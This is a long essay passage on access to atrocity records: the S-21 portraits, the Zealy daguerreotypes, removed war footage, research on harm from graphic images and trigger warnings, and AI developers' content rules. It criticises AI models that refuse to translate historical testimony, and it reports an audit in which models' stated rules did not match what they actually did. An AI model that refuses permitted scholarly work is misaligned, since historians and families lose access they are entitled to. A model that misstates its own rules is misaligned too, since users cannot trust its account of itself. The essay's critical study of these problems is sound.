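In 1993 two American photographers, Chris Riley and Doug Niven, found thousands of deteriorating negatives at the Tuol Sleng museum in Phnom Penh, the site of the Khmer Rouge prison S-21. They cleaned and catalogued them and made prints from a selection. In 1997 the Museum of Modern Art in New York showed 22 of the portraits of prisoners, with a short wall text and almost no names. Critics objected that an art museum was inviting visitors to admire the prints as photographs, and that Cambodians had too little say in the exhibition. Supporters could answer that few Americans knew about S-21 and that no international court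 had tried anyone for the killings.

Both sides had a point, but much of the objection was to how the portraits were presented. More names and a fuller history of the prison would have answered part of it without hiding any faces. In *Archiving the Unspeakable* (2014), the archivist Michelle Caswell describes later uses of the portraits that are easier to defend. Families have used them to learn that a missing relative died at S-21, and the prison's records helped to convict its commandant, Duch, in 2010. If the museum had closed the collection in 1979 because no prisoner had consented, it would have protected the dead from visitors' stares but denied their relatives an important way to learn what had happened to them.

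Altering photographs of victims has done more damage than displaying them. In April 2021 *Vice* published colourised versions of S-21 portraits, and readers soon noticed that the artist had added smiles to some of the prisoners' faces. Cambodia's culture ministry condemned the pictures as an insult to the victims, and *Vice* took them down. The originals were still in the archive, so anyone could compare them with the colourised versions and see what the artist had changed.

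### The Zealy daguerreotypes

In 1850 the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz was looking for evidence that human races had separate origins. Men at Joseph Zealy's studio in Columbia, South Carolina, forced seven enslaved people to undress partly or fully, and Zealy photographed them for Agassiz. The 15 daguerreotypes, early photographs on silver-plated copper, include portraits of a man named Renty and his daughter Delia. They are among the oldest known photographs of enslaved people in the United States.

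Tamara Lanier, a probation officer in Connecticut, had grown up with stories of an ancestor called Papa Renty. In 2010, as ProPublica recounts, the owner of a sandwich shop found Renty's picture online and emailed her a link. A note inside one daguerreotype's case named the plantation owner, B.F. Taylor, and Lanier used the name to search his family's inventories of enslaved people. A rule that hid every image of a half-dressed captive might have kept her from finding the man she believed was her ancestor.

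When Lanier visited the Peabody Museum that year, she signed a form promising to seek permission before publishing anything, and gave up her purse and phone. She felt she was entering a prison, though reading rooms often have such rules to protect their collections.

Her larger complaint was that Harvard used the pictures as it liked and would not engage with her. The state's highest court summarises her allegations in *Lanier v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (FindLaw's copy). In 2011 she asked the university's president how Harvard planned to use the images and requested a formal review of her family research. The president replied that museum staff would pass on anything new, but they never did. In 2017 Harvard put Renty's face on the cover of an anthropology book and on a conference programme without telling her. Between 2009 and 2016 the museum also charged fees, starting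 at $50, for permission to use the photographs, according to ARCS, an association of museum registrars.

Lanier sued in 2019. That December, the museum's director proposed making the daguerreotypes more accessible, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Peabody Director Proposes Increasing Public Access to Slave Photos* (2019). Wider access alone would not have helped Lanier much, because she was asking for a say in how people saw the pictures.

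In 2022 the court rejected Lanier's claim to own the images but allowed her to sue for emotional distress. It held that Harvard, because of its part in making the images, owed Lanier a duty of care once she had come forward with documents. Harvard maintained that its experts had found no link between her and Renty. Such links are very hard to prove, because slaveholders seldom recorded families. Some scholars and lawmakers want Congress to give African Americans a way to reclaim such objects, as a 1990 law does for Native Americans. The bioarchaeologist Michael Blakey told ProPublica that such a law would need to rely less on direct descendants and more on descendant communities, which include the families of people enslaved in the same place.

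The two sides settled in May 2025. Harvard agreed to give up all 15 daguerreotypes and made a confidential payment. Lanier wanted a museum in South Carolina to display them publicly, her lawyers wrote in Ben Crump Law's *Harvard returns photos of enslaved ancestors after lawsuit*. The International African American Museum in Charleston took charge of them late that year. In its announcement, *From Pseudoscience to Homecoming* (2026), the museum planned a late October 2026 exhibition focused on the seven people rather than Agassiz's project. The exhibition is called "They Lived", according to WTMA's *‘They Lived’ exhibit highlights the lives of seven enslaved people* (2026). The fragile plates stay under strict conservation while visitors see reproductions, according to Charleston City Paper's *IAAM welcomes home controversial images relinquished by Harvard* (2026).

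A restriction on reuse would have served the people pictured. If Harvard had consulted Lanier before putting Renty on a book cover, historians could still have studied the plates. When the art magazine Hyperallergic reported the settlement, it described the photographs in words and told readers that it was leaving them out because they were dehumanising. Its readers lost little, since they knew what was missing and could find the images elsewhere. An image filter could not have distinguished the book cover from the Charleston exhibition, because both show the same face.

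### Footage that platforms remove

Much of the evidence from recent wars first appears on social media, and a platform may delete it before any archivist sees it. In December 2020 the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which sets standards for people who gather public online material for courts and human rights inquiries.

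A screenshot of a video is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. Under the Protocol, an investigator should save the media file itself, along with the web address, the page's source code, any available data about the upload, and the time of capture. The investigator should also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. If somebody later changes even one frame, the file's hash will almost certainly no longer match the original. The investigator should also keep a log of everyone who has handled the file.

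The Protocol also recommends that organisations help investigators cope with the distress of watching violent footage, for instance by having them turn off the sound when they don't need it. The investigators still watch the footage, but this makes it easier to bear.

None of this helps if a platform deletes the video before anyone saves it. In 2021 the same Berkeley centre published *Digital Lockers*, a study of how an archive might hold social media evidence of atrocities. Human Rights Watch had called for something similar in 2020. The platform would still remove a graphic video from public view, but a copy would go to a secure store. Courts, investigators and approved researchers could then apply to see it, under the kind of vetted access that archivists use.

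Footage in an evidence locker might identify protesters or witnesses, so a leak could get people killed. An abusive government's prosecutors might also apply for access. American privacy law is also an obstacle. After Facebook removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military in 2018, it kept the deleted material, and The Gambia asked an American court to order its release for a genocide case. A magistrate judge largely agreed in September 2021, but a district judge reversed the main part of that order in December, holding that the law protected the deleted posts.

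As of 2026 there appears to be no general archive that routinely receives what the large platforms remove. Since 2022 European Union law has required hosting companies to keep removed terrorist content for six months, so that courts can review the removal and police can investigate. This covers some war footage, but six months is short when trials for atrocities often begin decades later. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, also keeps a database of evidence of international crimes, but the evidence comes from national authorities, not platforms. Volunteers and non-profit groups such as the Syrian Archive do much of the remaining preservation by copying footage while it is still online.

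### How an archive refuses

The International Council on Archives asks institutions to disclose that closed material exists. Its *Technical Guidance on Managing Archives with Restrictions* (2014) covers how to describe restricted records, document each decision and review it later. The council also provides sample withdrawal sheets, the notices that staff leave in place of items they remove. A historian who finds one in a folder knows that something is missing and can ask for it.

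The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe holds that any refusal of access to a historical document should come with reasons and be open to appeal before an independent authority. It also says that access should not depend on why the person wants the document. The *Access appeals process* of Wellcome Collection, a London library of medical history, covers requests to close open records as well as to open closed ones.

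Appeals can work, but they are slow. In *The National Archives v The Information Commissioner*, a British tribunal ordered the archive in 2026 to disclose information requested in February 2024.

A chatbot's refusal usually comes with none of this. El Touny could only guess why Copilot would not summarise two articles, and had no independent body to ask. A research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, objects in the collection by Lee and colleagues that the models' ethical guardrails are not public. That is too sweeping, since OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, but a published policy does not tell a user which rule or filter blocked a particular page. An omission is worse than a refusal, because a translation that drops a paragraph has no withdrawal sheet to show that something is missing.

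An archive's refusal can be harder to get around than an AI model's. If a model declines to translate a memoir, the memoir is no less available, and the user can try another model within a minute. Historians shut out of Arolsen had no alternative, and Lanier had to sue Harvard to get a proper answer.

Archivists and AI developers also tend to restrict access to protect different people. Archives mostly close files to protect the people who appear in them or a state's secrets, and they use content notes to warn readers about distressing material. When a model refuses to translate testimony because it is too graphic, its developer is assuming, as archivists rarely have to, that reading the testimony would harm the user enough to justify withholding it.

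## What studies of viewers find about harm and concern

For more than twenty years, psychologists have studied whether violent material harms viewers, mostly by asking people how they felt after following news of terrorist attacks and mass shootings. They have found a fairly consistent link between coverage and distress. They know much less about whether the coverage causes the distress, and very little about people who seek out historical documents.

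### Distress after news coverage

In April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Two to four weeks later, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 American adults online, with extra participants from Boston and New York (*Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings*, 2014). Participants estimated how many hours a day they had spent on television, radio, print, website and social media coverage in the week after the bombing. They also rated how often they had experienced 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge.

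The odds of high acute stress were about 9.6 times as high among people who reported six or more hours a day as among those who reported less than an hour and a half, after adjustment for earlier diagnoses of depression or anxiety and several other differences. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 24.4, because only 4.5% of the sample was highly stressed. The six-hour group made up roughly a quarter of the sample, so even if it included every highly stressed person, more than four in five of its members were not highly stressed.

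Following the coverage heavily also predicted more stress than direct exposure to the bombing did. But Holman and colleagues counted people as directly exposed if someone close to them had been at the site. About 9.6% of the sample met that definition, and only 1.2% had been at or near the site themselves. The comparison is therefore mostly between heavy followers of the news and the friends and relatives of people who were there. In their 2024 review of the field, *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver overstated the finding by describing it as a comparison with being present at the site.

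The Boston survey shows only an association. Frightened people may follow the news more closely, and the researchers thought the influence most likely runs in both directions.

Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, followed the same panel for three years. They analysed 4,165 people who had answered at least two of four surveys, the last of which began five days after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. Hours of Boston coverage correlated at 0.33 with post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later, so hours alone account for about 11% of the variation in symptoms. At the two-year mark, people who had reported more symptoms worried more about future attacks. Both the symptoms and the worry predicted more hours of Pulse coverage and greater acute stress after that shooting.

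The sequence of surveys supports a causal explanation better than a single survey could, but a lasting trait such as general anxiousness could still produce the whole pattern. Thompson and colleagues also added some links to their statistical model after seeing that they improved its fit, so other researchers should test the final version on new data.

*Comprehensive Review of Chronic Stress Pathways* (2024) describes a similar link outside this American panel, in France after the November 2015 Paris attacks. The link was strongest in people who followed more than four hours of coverage a day. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* (2021), a study of those attacks, notes that its single survey cannot show cause either.

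Hours of coverage are a crude measure of exposure to graphic images, because they can include time spent listening to the radio. In a later analysis of the Boston panel, summarised in the 2024 review, researchers asked how often people had seen bloody pictures. Those who had seen them more often had more post-traumatic symptoms and functioned less well six months after the bombing, even after adjustment for hours of coverage. This is the survey result most relevant to a rule against gore, but it is a correlation.

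Experiments can show cause, but so far they have measured effects only over minutes. *A nervous wait* (2023) showed 220 Americans a mock Instagram feed that mixed 20 unpleasant pictures with 40 pleasant or neutral ones. Average anxiety rose to between "somewhat" and "moderately" anxious. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 104 people saw a similar feed with grey squares in place of the unpleasant pictures, and their anxiety did not change. So unpleasant pictures make people anxious for a short time. The pictures came from a standard research set, not an archive of atrocities, and the researchers measured anxiety only immediately afterwards.

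### Who is most affected

In the Boston survey, people with an earlier diagnosis of depression or anxiety reported more stress. But the link between coverage and stress was about as strong in people without a diagnosis, so a rule that protected only the first group would miss many others. Research on other disasters suggests the link may be stronger in people with existing mental health problems. *Silent echoes* (2026) cites a study of Hurricane Katrina in which such people reported more depression after following the news, even if the storm had not affected them personally.

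Sharing an identity with the victims is also associated with more stress. The Pulse shooting took place on Latin Night at a gay club, and a survey that began five days later found higher acute stress among LGBTQ+ and Hispanic Americans. According to the 2024 review, this was partly because they followed more of the coverage.

The people most likely to find a record upsetting often have the best reason to see it. Tamara Lanier was looking for an ancestor, and the Cambodians who searched the S-21 portraits were looking for missing relatives. A rule that withheld records from people at higher risk of distress would shut out families like these first.

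### People who view such material for a living

Investigators, archivists and content moderators may see more violent material in a week than most readers see in years. *Mental Health Functioning in the Human Rights Field* (2015) reports an online survey of 346 current and former human rights workers. Of these, 19.4% met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and another 18.8% came close. Symptoms were worse in people who had been exposed to more trauma in their work, in perfectionists, and in people who judged their own work harshly.

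These figures are high, but they are weak evidence about the effects of watching footage. Many human rights workers also interview survivors or face danger themselves, and people who were already struggling may have been more willing to answer the survey.

*A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (2024) gathers evidence on staff who handle records of other people's trauma. It reports that 25% of the members of an American task force on internet crimes against children had high levels of self-reported secondary traumatic stress, which is PTSD-like symptoms from dealing with someone else's trauma. Forensic scientists who worked in the field reported more of it than those in the laboratory. The researchers found no study of how common the condition is among content moderators, even though there were 100,000 moderators in 2014 by one estimate.

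*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, whose own staff passed on the link. An 80% response rate is very good, but a survey of current employees misses anyone who quit because the work had become unbearable, so it may understate the harm.

A model's refusal can make this work harder. An investigator with 500 videos could use a model's descriptions to choose which to watch closely, but if the model refuses to describe them, she may have to watch them all. None of these studies tested whether descriptions reduce stress. The forensic scientists' answers suggest that distance helps, though field and laboratory jobs also differ in other ways.

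### Warnings and warning screens

Platforms and archives often warn viewers instead of withholding the material, hoping that people will prepare themselves or turn away. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet combined the results of the existing experiments on such warnings in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). They write in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that these results came from 12 studies with more than 7,000 participants, and that nearly all the results included trauma survivors.

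Life in Mind's page of the same title gives the effect sizes from the 2022 preprint. The effect size, d, is the difference between warned and unwarned people, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Outcome | Effect of a warning (d) | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress before seeing the material | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Emotional reaction to the material | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
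| Avoiding the material | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding of the material | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Warnings made people more anxious while they waited and did not measurably reduce their reaction to what followed. Bridgland and colleagues suggest that people learn from a warning that something upsetting is coming, but not how to cope with it. They doubt that better wording would help, since they saw little difference between versions. An experiment by Willems and colleagues gives some reason to keep trying to improve the wording. According to PsyPost's *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, they concluded that a brief warning may be counterproductive if it gives no specific information. An archive's note that a file contains photographs of executions would at least be specific.

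Most people also click through warning screens. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, between 80% and 85% of participants uncovered a blurred Instagram image or said they would. In *A nervous wait*, 263 Americans scrolling through a mock feed uncovered an average of 71% of the screened pictures, and about half uncovered every one they came across. *To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) found that people with higher levels of depression and other vulnerabilities were no more likely than others to leave the screens in place.

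In *A nervous wait*, people who saw only the screens and couldn't look underneath became somewhat more anxious (d = 0.39), while people who saw grey squares did not. When the researchers showed everyone the unpleasant pictures, seeing a screen first made no clear difference to how anxious people became.

People behave much the same way on their own phones. In 2025 Bridgland and two colleagues asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a seven-day diary of the warnings they saw. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning went on to view the content, mostly out of curiosity, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). Participants with more symptoms of PTSD, anxiety or depression were again no more likely to avoid it. Most of the research on screens comes from this one group in Australia, so it would be good for other laboratories to repeat it.

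These results show that screens mostly fail to keep vulnerable people from looking. But people in the mock feed left 29% of the unpleasant pictures covered, so the screens let them avoid pictures they would otherwise have seen. An AI refusal withholds the material from everybody, including the majority who would have clicked.

A person who clicks to reveal a blurred image may not be glad they looked. Someone scrolling past the image also knows almost nothing about what it shows, whereas a historian who asks for a translation of a named memoir usually knows roughly what it contains.

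### Concern, donations and opinions

Editors who publish photographs of the dead often hope that readers will act. The best figures on whether they do come from Sweden. On 2 September 2015, a photograph taken on a Turkish beach of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned, reached more than 20 million people on social media. The next day it was on front pages around the world. By then the Syrian war had killed about 250,000 people, and foreign newspapers had been reporting the rising toll for years.

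The Swedish Red Cross had been collecting for Syrian refugees since 4 August. Average daily donations rose from 34,284 kronor in the week before the photograph to 1,908,437 in the week after it, an increase to about 55 times the earlier level. They fell to 404,626 kronor in the second week and to 57,990 by the sixth, which was not statistically different from the level before the photograph. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" jumped and then declined, though they stayed above their August level for the rest of September.

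Some of the response lasted. The number of people signing up to donate monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and very few of them had cancelled by January.

These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. The photograph came with a name, a family's story and enormous news coverage, so nobody can say how much effect the picture had by itself. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* (2020) offers a rough contrast, noting that the drowning of 700 refugees in May 2016 received far less coverage and moved no politicians to a compassionate response. Numbers alone seem to have little effect, but a story about one named child might have raised a good deal of money without the picture.

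*(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability* reports that 83% of the private refugee sponsors surveyed in Canada said Kurdi's death had influenced them very much or somewhat. The survey covered only people who had become sponsors, and they were explaining their motives afterwards.

The photograph is also weak evidence in favor of showing gore. Kurdi lies face down in his clothes, with no visible wound, and a filter that scored images for blood and injury would probably allow the picture. Holman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there is no rigorous evidence that graphic images lead people to help others. The Swedish donations don't contradict them, because the picture that moved people there showed a death but almost nothing graphic.

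Experiments with real atrocity footage are rare. The 2024 review describes one from 2017 in which Grizzard and colleagues showed volunteers scenes of a mass execution of Iraqis by the Islamic State group. Footage of this kind can increase anger and disgust, which can increase moral sensitivity and the wish for governments to act. According to the review, the experiments in this area used small groups of student volunteers.

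It is also unclear whether a stronger wish for action is a benefit. Propagandists want the same result, and leaders on both sides of the war in Gaza have said they circulated graphic footage to win support. A teacher or historian would probably rather know whether viewers understood the event better, which none of these studies tested.

Thompson and colleagues found that people who were distressed by one attack reacted more strongly to the next. Sontag claimed that repeated images numb people, but this finding suggests that repetition can sensitise some viewers, at least where the feeling is fear for their own safety. The quick fall in Swedish donations suggests that compassion for strangers may follow a different pattern.

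### Readers who ask for a document

Most of the evidence on harm concerns people who watched hours of news, often with repeated clips, soon after an attack that frightened them. Someone who asks a model to translate a deposition from 1946 has chosen the document, will probably read it once or a few times, and will read text rather than watch video. Each difference plausibly lowers the risk. Holman and colleagues list the effect of written descriptions, as opposed to video or photographs, as an open question.

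*Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* (Kimble, Flack and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to this situation. The researchers offered 355 students at four American universities a passage describing physical and sexual assault, along with a milder alternative. More than 96% read the harsher passage. Students with more PTSD symptoms found it more distressing, but two weeks later neither they nor students who had lived through similar violence showed an increase in trauma symptoms. Reading one literary passage is much less exposure than spending a month in an archive, but the result gives little support to the idea that a competent adult needs protection from a page of testimony.

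Choosing to watch doesn't remove all risk. Americans who chose to watch part of an Islamic State beheading video in 2014 tended to have experienced more violence in their own lives and to be more afraid of future terrorism. They may have watched because they were afraid, or become more afraid by watching. Holman and colleagues urge people to stop watching and sharing such footage, but would rather inform the public about the risks than ban the footage.

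The evidence is weakest for children. The large American surveys covered adults, and the youngest people in the Australian diary study were 17. The 2024 review cites a study of London schoolchildren who saw the attacks of 11 September 2001 only on television and reported intrusive images, post-traumatic symptoms and poor functioning six months later. That study is a reason for caution, but it again concerns live news coverage and cannot show how a 14-year-old would respond to a translated diary in a history lesson. A service that knows a user is a child can reasonably apply a stricter setting to graphic images without applying it to everyone else.

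## What the written rules of AI developers and platforms allow

Meta and YouTube use age limits to keep some graphic material available to adults. Their rules also provide for warning screens and removals, while an AI developer's rules can lead a model to refuse a request.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out what its models may produce, and separate usage policies apply to its customers. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should behave, and its *Usage Policy* governs what people do with them. Google has guidelines for its Gemini app and adjustable filters for developers. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy covers Facebook and Instagram, and YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* cover videos, comments and live streams. Companies that host users' material in the European Union must also follow a 2021 regulation on terrorist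 content.

| Rules | Default | Documentary exception | Who must show that it applies | What happens to the material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | No extreme gore or hateful content | Historical, news, scientific and artistic contexts; translation of text the user supplies | The user, through the request | The model refuses or leaves out the detail |
| Anthropic | No promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence | None, but the rule does not ban depiction | Nobody | Anthropic may block the output or suspend the user |
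| Google | No gratuitous or shocking violence | Educational, documentary, scientific and artistic contexts | The user, through the request | The model refuses, or a filter blocks the text |
| Meta | No videos of dismemberment, exposed organs, burned bodies or throat-slitting | Raising awareness of abuses | The person posting, usually in the caption | Meta removes it, or screens it and limits it to adults |
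| YouTube | No violence meant to shock; no badly mutilated corpses | Educational, documentary, scientific and artistic contexts | The uploader, usually inside the video | YouTube removes it or limits it to adults |
| EU regulation | No incitement to terrorism or other terrorist content | Education, journalism, art, research and countering terrorism | Whoever assesses the material must find its true purpose | The host removes it within an hour of an official order |

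### What a model may write

OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from responding with extreme gore except in historical and news contexts, though the rule's heading refers to gore in general. Developers cannot override this rule. A museum that builds a research tool on OpenAI's models therefore depends on the model to recognise that a request is historical.

OpenAI's rule on quoting propaganda requires more than historical context. In one of its examples, a user asks for a piece of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, and for an explanation of the harm. A good reply labels the quotation as extremist propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people. OpenAI rejects a reply that gives the same quotation, dates it to the 1930s and calls it a common slogan, because it lacks critical framing. Archive catalogue entries often resemble the rejected reply, since cataloguers record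 where a leaflet came from and leave the judgement to the reader.

The exception for translating and summarising applies only to text the user supplies, not to a link or a title. The model must not fill in missing parts of content that the rules would otherwise disallow, which could stop it from suggesting the lost words on a torn leaflet. OpenAI reasons that a translation gives someone who already has the text little extra ability to do harm. The rules on hate and extremism come under the same heading of sensitive content as the rule on gore, so the exception appears to cover perpetrators' papers too.

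OpenAI's models may never produce sexual content involving minors, even as a translation, but they may discuss child abuse in non-graphic terms. If an investigator pasted in a girl's detailed statement about her rape by soldiers, then on the plain wording of the rule, the model could summarise the statement in general terms but could not translate it in full. A court may need the details that such a summary leaves out, although an absolute rule is easy to defend when the aim is to prevent abuse material.

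OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and honesty about what the model can do, not gore or translation.

Anthropic has changed its wording more. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) barred customers from generating "violent or gory content that is inspired by real acts of violence" or depicting graphic violence. Read literally, this banned translating almost any account of a massacre. The current version, which took effect in November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, bans promoting, trivialising or glorifying graphic violence. A historian who translates testimony does none of these, so the rule needs no documentary exception. The ban on depicting sex acts also has no such exception and, read literally, could cover testimony about rape.

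The constitution leaves most such decisions to Claude's judgement and reserves firm prohibitions for a few very dangerous or abusive kinds of request. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best overall. Most people asking for a translation of a 1946 deposition would be relatives, students or historians. Claude can also give some weight to a user's stated reasons, even though it cannot check them. This approach suits historical material well, but it makes Claude's responses harder to predict than a specific rule would.

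Google's guidelines for the Gemini app treat educational and documentary purposes as relevant context. Google's adjustable filters have no similar provision, and developers have no setting for marking a text as testimony.

### What a platform may show

Meta treats videos more strictly than photographs. Outside medical settings, it removes videos of dismemberment, exposed organs, burned bodies and throat-slitting, but it puts still images of the same things behind a warning screen and limits them to adults. Kenneth Jarecke's photograph of the burned Iraqi soldier could stay on Facebook behind a warning screen, while a video of the same scene would normally be removed. Meta also puts warning screens on most other images of violent death and of brutality against restrained people, which would include the photographs of Emmett Till's body and many of those from Abu Ghraib.

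Meta removes an image it would otherwise show behind a warning screen if the accompanying text expresses pleasure in the suffering. Some white Americans who sent lynching postcards wrote gloating messages on them. A historian who transcribes such a message is not expressing that pleasure, but the rule has no exception for quotations.

The exception for raising awareness appears only in the introduction to Meta's standard, where the company promises to allow room for people who condemn human rights abuses. The detailed list of banned videos has no matching clause. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* is clearer, stating that the company allows some graphic content about current events and may screen it or hide it from children.

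YouTube's rules depend partly on the uploader's intent. It bans footage of corpses, torture and attacks if the purpose is to shock or disgust viewers, and bans footage of corpses with massive injuries whatever the purpose. It may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material, but it decides case by case and warns that adding context does not guarantee an exception. It helps to state who appears in the footage, where and when the events took place, and why the uploader is showing it.

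YouTube wants educational videos with graphic violence to give context in the pictures or sound, because viewers may see the video on another website without its title or description. For videos of war zones and humanitarian crises, context in the title or description can be enough. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) dates a wider set of public interest exceptions, including parliamentary proceedings, to December 2025.

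YouTube suggests adding narration or text to the footage. This helps an ordinary viewer but conflicts with the Berkeley Protocol's advice to preserve the original file, because adding a caption to the picture changes the file's hash. Witnesses can keep the original and post an edited copy, but many will not know to do this.

YouTube may make no exception for some material, including footage of violent sexual assault or the act of decapitation, and unmodified copies of videos made by terrorist groups. The same applies to footage that a perpetrator filmed during a deadly event if weapons, violence or injured victims are visible or audible. An apparently earlier version of YouTube's page ruled out exceptions for such footage, whereas the current one says only that YouTube may not allow it.

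This clause could exclude important evidence. In 1995 members of a Serbian paramilitary unit, the Scorpions, filmed themselves killing six Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. Prosecutors in The Hague showed the tape in 2005, Serbian television broadcast parts of it, and police soon arrested several of the men. A documentary that showed the killings today could not count on an exception, even if it explained them carefully.

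The EU regulation uses a narrower definition. Material counts as terrorist content if, for example, it incites an attack, recruits members or gives instructions for making weapons, so gore alone does not qualify. Article 1(3) excludes material shared for education, journalism, art or research, and requires an assessment of its "true purpose". The exclusion is good protection as written, but a host that receives an official removal order has one hour to comply, which leaves little time to consult a historian.

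### Context that a filter cannot see

Most of these exceptions depend on information outside the violent sentence or image, such as a caption, a user's earlier message, or the cover page that identifies a document as a court deposition. A filter that scores a single frame or paragraph does not receive this information, so it cannot apply exceptions that depend on it.

A caption can strongly affect whether Meta should allow graphic footage. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, considered a 2023 video from a hospital in Gaza. According to an extract in CYRILLA, the Board agreed with Meta that the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen even if internal organs had been visible, because its words condemned the violence or raised awareness of it. Without a caption, the case for keeping the same footage up would have been much weaker.

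Even an explicit caption may not be enough, as happened at first with the two posts in the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (September 2026). Other posts give moderators no context. One example in a 2023 discussion by Meta's policy team about videos of human rights abuses had no caption. Someone filming after an attack may have a poor connection and no time to write a caption, or may fear that the details would identify the people in the video.

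OpenAI acknowledges that a model will often lack the context to tell whether someone is misusing its exception for translation. Anthropic tells customers that a block from its real-time safeguards does not by itself mean they broke its policy. The company lets some cybersecurity and life sciences users apply for adjusted safeguards, but names no such programme for historians. An archive that already vets its researchers could reasonably ask for one.

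### Why the wording is strict

Meta explained its strictness in *Violent and Graphic Content in Human Rights Abuse Contexts* (2023), a presentation to its policy forum. The company wanted to protect the dignity of the people in the videos, avoid normalising violence, and limit psychological harm to viewers. The policy team consulted 119 outside stakeholders, who could not agree on a general definition of a "human rights abuse context".

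The team considered two options. The first was to keep the existing rule, under which Meta removed the most graphic videos by default and restored some as newsworthy, individually or in groups during a crisis. The second would have put videos of dismemberment, exposed organs and burned bodies behind a warning screen when someone shared them to raise awareness. Videos of decapitation and throat-slitting would still have needed a newsworthiness decision.

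Meta also surveyed 23,400 adults in 13 countries. Of these, 79% supported keeping the most disturbing videos of human rights abuses on Facebook, 59% with a warning label and 20% without. But the team recommended keeping the existing rule, and Meta's current standard still removes such videos by default. The survey suggests that the public would have accepted warning labels instead of removal. It is weak evidence that people want these videos in their own feeds, since someone can support keeping a video up without wanting to come across it.

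Hostile users, one of the concerns Meta listed, are a real danger. If a sentence of condemnation were enough to keep footage of a killing online, the killer's admirers could add one. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed part of his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours. The man who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 also livestreamed his attack, and he wrote that a clip of the Christchurch attack had helped to radicalize him.

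People can easily lie to a model about who they are. OpenAI argues that if a model agreed to tailor political persuasion to someone who asked to have their own mind changed, anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A false claim to be a teacher or a historian works the same way, because a model usually cannot check it.

How much such a lie matters depends on what the liar would get. Someone pretending to be a historian could be after instructions for a bomb, and OpenAI sensibly allows no historical exception for those. An English translation of a survivor's deposition, however, could hardly help anyone commit a crime. A recruitment pamphlet is a harder case, since a translation can be used to recruit people in another language. A liar on a platform gets an audience, so the case for strict wording is much stronger for new attack videos on YouTube than for testimony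 in a chatbot. The clause on perpetrators' footage would be easier to defend if it separated new attacks from historical ones like Srebrenica.

### Whether models follow the rules they state

A user whose request is refused may ask the model what its rules are. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether the answer is reliable. It covered four models and 45 categories of potentially harmful requests, including hate speech and sexual violence. For each category, Mittal asked each model when it would refuse, when it would comply, and whether a professional or fictional setting would change its answer.

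The answers were then sorted into absolute rules, rules with exceptions, and answers too vague to test. Mittal then gave each model 11,874 test prompts in new conversations that did not mention the stated rules, for a total of 47,496 observations. The consistency score is the share of testable cases in which the model did what its stated rule predicted, averaged over the categories.

| Model | Absolute rules | Rules with exceptions | Too vague to test | Consistency score |
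| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 36 | 0 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 11 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 12 | 13 | 0.80 |

All four models stated the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories. Most violations occurred when a model's stated rule was to refuse every request of a certain kind, but it complied with one. For example, DeepSeek's stated rule was to always refuse to help with religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when Mittal asked for one. On hate speech, o4-mini refused to describe its policy.

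The rules DeepSeek reported also required it to refuse, with no exceptions, any request that "depicts, describes, or promotes sexual violence in any form". Following this rule would prevent it from translating a rape survivor's testimony to a tribunal. But these models often broke their stated rules, so a historian should not rely on a model's statement that its policy forbids a translation. The developer's published text is better evidence of the policy, and the historian can find out what the model will do by trying the translation.

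The audit provides almost no evidence on whether models apply documentary exceptions. All 14,072 violations came from plainly harmful prompts that gave no legitimate purpose, so refusal was the expected response under the stated rules every time. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on those prompts. The highest scorer, o4-mini, also refused every prompt in a set that Mittal describes as seemingly toxic but benign, and none of those refusals counted as a violation.

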